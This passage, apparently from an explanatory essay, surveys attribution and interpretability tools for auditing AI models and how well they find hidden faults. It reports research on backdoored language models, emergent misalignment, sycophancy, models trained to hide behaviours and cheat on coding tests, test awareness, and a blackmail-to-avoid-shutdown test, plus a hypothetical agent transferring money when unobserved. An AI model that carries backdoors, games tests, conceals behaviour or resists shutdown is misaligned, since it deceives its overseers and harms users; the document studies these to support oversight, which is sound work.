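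A clustering algorithm then groups similar heatmaps. It also computes numbers called eigenvalues from the table of similarities, and a large jump between two successive eigenvalues suggests how many well-separated groups there are. A person looks at each group and works out what its heatmaps have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one group, the scores lay on a horse and rider, and in another they lay on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the other two they lay on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The tag produced two groups because the method compares heatmaps position by position, so a fault that appeared in a different place in every picture might not produce a clear group.

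SpRAy also revealed a fault in how the deep network recognised aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. The clusters showed that the network sometimes relied on the padding that software had added to make pictures square. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

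*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* repeated the analysis on handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red. The heatmaps for zeros fell into two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. The study points out that individual heatmaps can't show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' most interesting case for overseers of agents is a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps gave the flippers almost no relevance. This was a clue that something was odd, but the researchers identified the strategy by watching the network play. It was nudging the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

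### Faults planted on purpose

These successes don't show how often heatmaps find hidden faults, because nobody knows how many faults the same researchers missed. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem by planting the faults themselves. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to every picture of one class.

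They then checked that each model had the intended fault. They added the signal to pictures that lacked it and that the model hadn't assigned to the chosen class, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of the pictures switched to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

Their three main measures compare pairs of heatmaps using a standard score for visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

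- **Known signal:** the faulty model's heatmap for a picture with the signal, compared with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the faulty model's heatmap for an ordinary picture, compared with the normal model's heatmap for the same picture. A high score is bad, because someone who sees only ordinary pictures would have no reason to suspect a fault.
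- **False alarm:** the normal model's heatmap for a picture with the signal, compared with the faulty model's. A high score is bad, because the normal model would look faulty too.

The table shows the scores for the bone-age models. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

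| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

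All four methods marked the tag fairly well in pictures that contained it, but none marked the blur, even when it was present. Zhou, Booth and colleagues had also found in 2021 that attribution methods did badly on signals that people can't easily see.

The false alarms are a more serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the *normal* model's heatmaps for tagged pictures with the ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient scored 0.76 for the normal model, which didn't use the tag, and 0.71 for the faulty model, which did. The other three methods scored the faulty model higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. A highlighted tag was therefore very weak evidence that a dog-breed model relied on it.

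The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag in ordinary pictures. But the scores are below 0.4 for three of the four methods, so the two models' heatmaps looked quite different. We can't tell whether this difference could warn anyone without knowing how much the heatmaps of two *normal* models differ. An overseer with only one model can't make either comparison.

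They advise that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. The analyst has to choose a picture that contains the signal and compute the heatmap for the class associated with that signal. Both steps require the analyst to have the suspicion already, but the hardest question for overseers is about faults nobody has thought to look for.

### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals.

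Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive an output is to a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
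|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model, and that among warned participants only those shown concept scores rejected it. This is fair if rejecting a model means rating it 2 or lower. But unwarned participants who saw heatmaps rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4, a statistically significant difference. A firm that required a 4 before releasing a model might have held this one back to examine it further.

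The warning didn't lower the median rating given by participants who had heatmaps. It did help those who had concept scores, probably because TCAV gives a separate score for the suspected signal once someone has named it. Participants with heatmaps had to decide for themselves whether the highlighted pixels were a problem.

### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable result by asking instead whether heatmaps contain any information about a hidden fault, whether or not people can see it. To test this, they replaced the human reader with a trained classifier.

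They used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a signal in the pictures of one class, which was a small square, a stripe or random noise. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones. They made integrated-gradients heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and trained the classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it was faulty. They then tested the classifier on heatmaps from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

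On the flat shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of heatmaps with the square, 83% with the stripe and 72% with the noise. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time for all three. It did almost as well on these shapes when the picture came from an unaffected class and contained no signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have warned a person.

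They also criticise Adebayo and colleagues' measures. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the known-signal score was still 0.965, compared with 1 for ideal heatmaps. Their own classifier got about 51% of the noise heatmaps right, which correctly shows that the heatmaps were useless. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between two images of random noise, so the score must depend heavily on how researchers scale the heatmaps and compute it. Small differences between the scores are therefore risky to interpret.

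The two studies are compatible, since a heatmap can contain a pattern that a trained classifier detects and a person doesn't. But the classifier had learned from the heatmaps of 70 models with exactly the fault it was looking for, and an overseer couldn't train such models without already knowing what the fault was. An overseer could plant many kinds of fault, train a detector on all of them and hope that it also recognises new ones. The experiments don't show whether this would work, because they tested each detector on the same kind of fault it had learned from.

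### Planted triggers, and faults in text

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers of three types in an image classifier, so that a picture containing a trigger would get a particular wrong label. They made the task easier for attribution methods by testing 16 of them on pictures that already contained a trigger, but the methods often failed to identify it. They also point out that any tool that works from a dataset can only study the features in that dataset.

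In 2021, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran similar tests on text classifiers. They planted shortcuts in the training data and checked whether attribution methods ranked the planted words highest. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did badly even on the simplest shortcuts. As Adebayo and colleagues summarise the result, a method's effectiveness depends on the task, the signal and other properties of the data. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

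The classifiers in that study were much smaller than current language models. More recent work, such as Tan and colleagues' contrastive heatmaps (2026), covers larger models and longer prompts. But Tan and colleagues started from answers they already knew to be wrong, so their results concern diagnosing known failures rather than finding hidden ones.

An overseer could adapt the planted-fault design to an agent by training some copies to make unauthorised transfers when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and leaving other copies normal. They would then compute heatmaps for both groups, on prompts with and without the phrase. The normal copies are essential because the phrase might score high in their heatmaps too.

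### The picture or the model?

False alarms raise the possibility that heatmaps mostly reflect what stands out in a picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This erases what the network learned about horses or dogs, so a heatmap that still looks the same can't be showing what it learned. The plain gradient's heatmaps changed, but those of guided backpropagation changed very little.

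This helps to explain guided backpropagation's scores in the 2022 experiments. For the tag, it had the best known-signal scores and the worst false-alarm scores. A method that mostly redraws the outlines in a picture would score this way, because it would mark the tag whether or not the model used it.

In 2023 Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, warned against using the randomisation check to rank methods. They showed that uninformative heatmaps can easily score highly on it. For example, a method that filled its heatmaps with new random numbers each time would pass, because the heatmaps would always change. They also found that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Parts that were strongly active before tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even a good heatmap should change only partly. Failing the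 check is still a reason for suspicion, but passing it shows little about whether a heatmap is informative.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) returned to the horse case and asked whether the heatmap would have highlighted the tag even if the model hadn't relied on it. They used 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none.

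The models with the shortcut learned to use it. Given a random dog picture and a random cat picture from a similar test set, they gave the dog picture the higher "dog" score 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when half the cats and half the dogs in the test set had the watermark. Models trained on the evenly divided set scored about 89% on every test set.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average score of the pixels under the watermark by the average score of all pixels in the picture. This ratio was typically about 2 for pictures with the watermark and about 1 for pictures without it, whichever training set the model had learned from. Across five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio. When the researchers compared only the models trained with the shortcut and those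 trained on the evenly divided set, the difference in training explained just 2–3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model, produced pictures similar to the heatmaps.

They also trained and tested models with the colour values reversed, so that bright pixels were stored as numbers close to zero instead of high ones. The pictures looked the same to a person, and the models were about as accurate as before. But SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less than its usual share. This makes sense for formulas that multiply by a pixel's stored value or its distance from an all-zero baseline, since both were now small for bright pixels. Another version of LRP still gave the area more than its usual share.

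Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect how much a feature stands out, and that researchers should re-examine earlier success stories. A defender of heatmaps could reply that an attribution is supposed to measure a feature's contribution to one output, and a watermark can contribute even if the model hasn't learned to treat it as a sign of a dog. The models that had never seen a watermark did get slightly worse when one appeared, so it was affecting them. But the defender would still be conceding the most important point here, that a highlighted watermark doesn't show that the model has learned a shortcut.

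The experiment was also limited because Clark and colleagues used one kind of network and default settings, and ignored the signs of the scores. Signed scores might have distinguished a watermark that consistently favoured "dog" from one that merely disturbed the output.

The horse finding still holds, because it rests on the effects of removing the tag and pasting it onto a car. It is less clear whether the heatmap highlighted the tag because the classifier relied on it. In the original study, the deep network's heatmap didn't highlight the tag, which suggests that LRP heatmaps reflect differences between the two classifiers. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for each classifier, which may account for part of the contrast.

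People can also deliberately manipulate a model or its inputs so that the attributions are misleading.

### How people misread heatmaps

Even a heatmap that marks exactly the right place can leave people with the wrong idea. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 200 participants and an imaginary AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. Each line had a peak or a valley added somewhere along it, which determined its class. The line's other bumps were about as large, so participants needed the heatmap to find the right one. The heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines. Guessing would be right half the time.

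| Heatmap's overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More accurate heatmaps helped on average, but not at every step. People did clearly worse with 70% overlap than with 100%, but not meaningfully worse with 55% than with 70%. The result for 85% was inconclusive. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many of the others did little better than chance.

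One reason is that a heatmap shows where something is but not which property of it matters. Participants still had to notice that the highlighted stretch contained a peak or a valley. Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could name the right feature, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the line underneath. An overseer reading a heatmap of a prompt might similarly report that the agent "focused on" a sentence without asking what in the sentence mattered.

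Baer and colleagues used no real model and had no group without heatmaps, so their study can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. But it avoids a weakness of many earlier studies, in which participants could recognise the objects in photographs without help. In reviewing those studies, Baer and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues found no clear link between how correct heatmaps were and how well people could predict a model's output. For some sets of images, more correct heatmaps went with worse predictions.

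Some of the difficulty remains even when the attribution is perfect. Adebayo and colleagues describe a study in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the coefficients of a linear model that predicted house prices. These coefficients describe exactly how each feature affects the output, yet people still had trouble spotting the model's mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output for new pictures.

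People are also poor judges of whether a heatmap has helped them. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of participants given perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Of those given the least accurate heatmaps, 37% agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guessing.

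## Attribution to features inside the model

A heatmap marks part of the input, but people must guess which property of that part mattered. The formulas used to make heatmaps can score anything inside a network that has a numerical value and affects the output, so an analyst can apply them to internal features instead of words or pixels. These features are directions in the model's internal activity, and many have a recognisable meaning. If a feature responds to threats wherever they appear, an overseer learns more from a high score for that feature than from a highlighted sentence.

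Analysts commonly find such features with a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each h is a number that measures how active its feature is. For any one token, almost all the h's are zero. People usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or by looking at which output words its direction makes more likely, so the name is a guess about what the feature does.

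### Scoring two million features

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI used attribution to look for the internal features, or "latents", behind bad behaviour. They start by asking how much less probable the completion would have been if a feature had been at its average level instead of its actual level while the model read the prompt. They measure this by the change in the loss L, which is higher when the completion is less probable.

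To answer the question exactly, they would have to run the model again for every feature, and they typically use a dictionary of 2 million. So they estimate the answer from a gradient:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation a at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The first factor, −(g · d), measures how fast the completion becomes more probable as the feature's activity increases. The second factor measures how far the feature's activity is above its average. This is gradient × input again, with an average as the baseline, but computed in a middle layer of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then average the score over the prompt's tokens.

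They compute the same scores for a second completion of the same prompt, one without the bad behaviour, and subtract. Suppose the payment agent sometimes transfers the money and sometimes asks the user first. Two of its features might have these values at one token:

| Feature | Activity above average | Gradient of loss, transfer | Gradient of loss, ask | Score for transfer | Score for ask | Difference |
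|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Being unobserved | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

"Urgency" has the higher score for the transfer, but its score for asking is almost as high. "Being unobserved" does more to explain why the agent transferred the money *rather than* asking. Subtracting one score from the other works as it does in contrastive heatmaps over inputs, except that it compares whole completions rather than just the next token.

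Scoring features also lets the analyst combine many prompts, because a feature such as "being unobserved" is the same in every prompt. Averaging scores by word position would be meaningless, since the twelfth word of one prompt has nothing to do with the twelfth word of another. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the differences over many pairs of completions, which reduces the influence of any particular wording.

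Like other gradient methods, the estimate fails where the function is flat, as with agent g. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this and suggest integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation as refinements. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover the simple formula, because the formula's scores need not add up to the change in output. But the scores could still be wrong, and moving a feature to its average level may be too large a change for a gradient to predict.

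### Checking by steering

Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use the scores to choose candidates. They take the 100 features with the largest differences and steer with each one, adding or removing its direction while the model writes new completions. Another model, GPT-5, grades the results. They also steer with random features to see how much an arbitrary intervention changes the behaviour.

Their first case study used a model that had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly, which is known as emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable completions. Many of the top features were associated with words that fit the behaviour, such as "outrage" for the first, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. Suppressing many of the 100 features made the model less misaligned, and many of them made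 a separate, well-behaved model misaligned when the researchers activated them.

The second study looked at a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The study used 148 pairs and gave similar results.

For comparison, they also chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. In both studies, fewer of these features could steer the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was smaller. This simpler rule can select features that reflect any difference between the models, including differences unrelated to the behaviour. It also requires two closely related models, whereas the attribution scores require only the one under investigation.

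The same feature ranked first in both studies. Of the features tested, it also steered the model most strongly towards the bad behaviour. Activating it raised misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. The passages that activated it most were heated political arguments, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

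This method meets two of the three requirements for an explanation much better than an ordinary heatmap does. The foil is explicit, because someone has to supply an acceptable completion. The researchers also test the causal claim by intervening. They suppress a feature in the misaligned model to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and activate it in the well-behaved model to see whether it is enough to produce the behaviour there. Suppression can still miss a cause that has a backup, just as deleting one statement from agent g's prompt didn't stop the transfer.

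How useful the result is to an overseer depends on the question. It provides a promising feature to suppress if the goal is to make the model behave better, but it is less useful for learning what aim the behaviour serves, because "provocative" isn't an aim. The feature also can't explain why one model became broadly misaligned while the other validated its users too readily, since it ranked first for both. Explaining that difference requires using one kind of bad behaviour as the foil for the other.

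The bigger limitation is that someone must already have examples of the behaviour. An overseer looking for a fault that nobody has thought of has no pairs to start from. Even a known fault can be difficult if the model always misbehaves on the prompts that trigger it, because it produces no acceptable completions to compare with the bad ones. The overseer could write one, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on completions the model itself produced.

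### High scores without control

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model change its behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. When the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English prompt, the model continues in French. Another Latin phrase makes it continue in German.

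Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several parts of the models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature identifies the triggered prompts perfectly. They then tested whether the features controlled the language of the output. The table gives the best results at one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, for one type of autoencoder trained on text with extra examples of the triggers. The residual stream is the running total to which attention and the token-by-token blocks add their outputs.

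| Where the features were | Best F1, French trigger | French after steering, no trigger | Fall in French when removed | Fall in German when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Token-by-token blocks | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

All three places had features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only features in the residual stream gave much control. Removing some of the features from these autoencoders stopped the trigger from producing German, but none of them made the model write German without the trigger when added. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the models saw little German in training.

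Those F1 scores measure detection. For the French trigger, the researchers also computed attributions by multiplying each feature's activity by the gradient of a contrast between French and English next words. In the model's last layer, three features that they had selected for detecting the trigger were among the 20 with the highest attributions on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts, respectively. Yet steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. With all three removed, the model wrote French on 77% of triggered prompts, compared with 71% before.

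Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as helping to produce the French output after earlier layers have determined the language. The attributions may even have been correct about the features' effect on the next word, because a feature can make the next French word slightly more probable without being able to switch the language of the whole continuation.

This result shows that the steering stage of OpenAI's method is essential. An auditor who reported the highest-scoring features without testing them could have named three that did nothing to stop the backdoor. The result doesn't refute the method, which scores features in a middle layer and would have rejected those three at the steering stage.

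Antoun and colleagues also simulated an audit in which nobody knows the trigger by training some autoencoders on text that never included it. One feature in the middle layer steered the model into French 91% of the time, and another steered it into German 93% of the time, although steering into German had failed with the autoencoders in the table. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. The reconstructions had lost something the backdoor needed, so these autoencoders couldn't show how the trigger worked. Training data limits how complete a dictionary of features can be, which matters for oversight because overseers worry most about rare behaviour.

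### Features that look alike

Even when attribution finds an important feature, the label given to it may be misleading. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give the example of a model that answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two of its active features both seem to be about green, judging by the passages that activate them and the words they make more likely. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged, but when the model is asked for green's code in web design, the same suppression makes it give the code for blue instead.

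The two features differ in the later features they influence. One leads to features for naming colours, including one for the word "green", and the other leads to features for writing colour codes. Goel and colleagues tested whether this information helps in general, using ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored its ranking from 0, if the right feature came first, to 1, if it came last. A random order would score 0.5 on average.

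With only the passages that activated each feature most, the score was 0.457, so the usual way of naming features was hardly better than chance at predicting which feature mattered. Adding the favoured words and the later features improved the score to 0.355. The test was small and preliminary, and its cases were chosen to be confusing, but such cases come up in audits. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and tried them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a well-known test where an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The only feature that made the model attempt blackmail was connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it.

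An attribution graph shows which features were active when a model responded to a prompt and links them with arrows, each labelled with a number for how much one feature contributed to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published in March 2025, describes this as tracing a model's "step-by-step" computation. For the question about grass, the graph could show a path from the colour features through the feature for saying "green" to the answer.

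This is closer to what an overseer needs to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation, because the overseer can compare the two sequences of steps. But the graph describes only one response to one prompt, and its arrows are still attributions. If the agent's graph had an arrow from "being unobserved" to "transfer", the overseer would still need to suppress the first feature and see whether the transfer stopped.

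### Learning the scores instead

Interventions can also be used to calculate the scores themselves. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradients can fail to identify the components that matter, while testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ runs. Their method instead learns a ranking of the components. At each step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-ranked components unchanged, and replaces the activity of the rest with their activity on a different prompt. It then adjusts the ranking so that the components it keeps better preserve the original output.

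On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, this method scored 5.6, and the next best entry scored 1.95. Arora and colleagues also applied it to the changes fine-tuning had made to a model's weights. Returning 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning stopped it refusing requests and left its capabilities intact. This comes closer than a heatmap can to explaining how training produced a behaviour, though it identifies only the changed weights and not the training examples that changed them.

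Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method because its scores only determine an order, so they don't have to sum to a particular total. More importantly, the method directly optimises the task the analyst cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. This is a fair reply, but the analyst has to define the task. To find the weights behind refusals, for example, the researchers first needed a way to recognise a refusal. An overseer who can't yet describe a fault can't define a task for the method to optimise.

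### Putting internal activity into words

Some newer tools produce sentences instead of scores. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training two copies of a language model together. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In the finished systems, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in activations, up from 30–40% at the start of this training.

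This method doesn't require examples of a particular fault, so it can suggest hypotheses that nobody has thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions eventually led them to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. An input heatmap might have highlighted "vodka", but it could not have pointed to the training data.

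Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from the auditing game. The model's hidden objective was to please reward models. Agents with the tool found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to the training data.

However, the descriptions can be false, and they sometimes mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading, such as a particular king when the passage names only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They also check important claims with other methods, including attribution graphs and steering. In one test, a model was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into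 activations, and steered the model with the difference, which worked only about half the time.

Claims about what a model suspects are the hardest to check. The tool sometimes reports that a model suspects it is being tested, even though the model hasn't written this anywhere. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the researchers checked whether such reports were less common when the model had less reason to suspect a test. They were rarer for real conversations than for test transcripts, and rewriting a test to be more realistic also reduced them. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to test awareness, though any single report could still be wrong.

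Some of these tools use attribution in a supporting role. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a language model represents at its middle layers and helps researchers to read intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. The lens averages gradients over many positions in text. To calculate them more reliably, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers had earlier used to make heatmaps of horse photographs.

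Developers already use such tools. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from its long-term project of fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

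Lindsey also says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" or on which parts of the context drove its decision. Input heatmaps were designed to identify those parts of the context, even if they do so unreliably.

### A contest between auditing tools

The largest comparison so far is less favourable to tools that look inside models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They trained each behaviour into four models, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, followed by one of two kinds of training not to confess it.

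An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set let the agent chat with the model, and 12 of them included one extra tool. At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
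| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use another AI model to write many varied prompts and show the investigator all the results, without looking inside the model under investigation. The five tools that do look inside helped on some of the easier models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they slightly lowered the investigator's success rate, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

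Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they made a large difference in one case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs. With a list of active features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of governments, it succeeded in eight. Two of the prompt-generating tools led to 15 successes each.

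For another model, the list included a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The feature was a useful clue because the model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to find the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool produces relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion.

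None of the 13 sets included an input heatmap, so AuditBench can't show whether heatmaps would have helped. AuditBench also didn't test OpenAI's method, because its own sparse autoencoder tool listed the most *active* features on 50 general prompts without estimating which of them contributed to any behaviour. The results still set a standard for heatmaps, since a heatmap that didn't raise the success rate above 35.5% would add nothing to ordinary conversation. The tool-to-agent gap is probably at least as wide for heatmaps, because a highlighted word is a less explicit clue than a feature with a description.

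The investigator was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same clues. All the behaviours came from deliberate, narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find than faults that arise gradually in ordinary training.

### Judging a method by what it achieves

AuditBench is the kind of test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team wants researchers to judge their methods by results on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards making AI safe.

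Sparse autoencoders are their main cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct an activation. They now think this taught them little, because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. They learned more from specific tasks, often because the results were disappointing. For instance, they had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

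The Google DeepMind team's example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's standard tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without a complete explanation of how the model recognises tests. The Google DeepMind team also advise trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail.

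By this standard, people who have an attribution should do better at a task than people who don't. Whether the attribution deserves to be called an explanation matters less. This is fair to heatmaps, because a method with no theoretical guarantee could still meet the standard. It also fits how Dupre la Tour and Mossing judged their scores, by counting how many of the chosen features could steer the model.

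The pragmatic approach still needs explanations. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers imagine a model that introduces a security flaw into important monitoring code. Its developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, because the two call for very different responses. The researchers think interpretability can help settle individual cases like this by gathering evidence for and against each possibility. But they consider it weak at giving complete or precise accounts, so they don't expect it to prove that a model is aligned.

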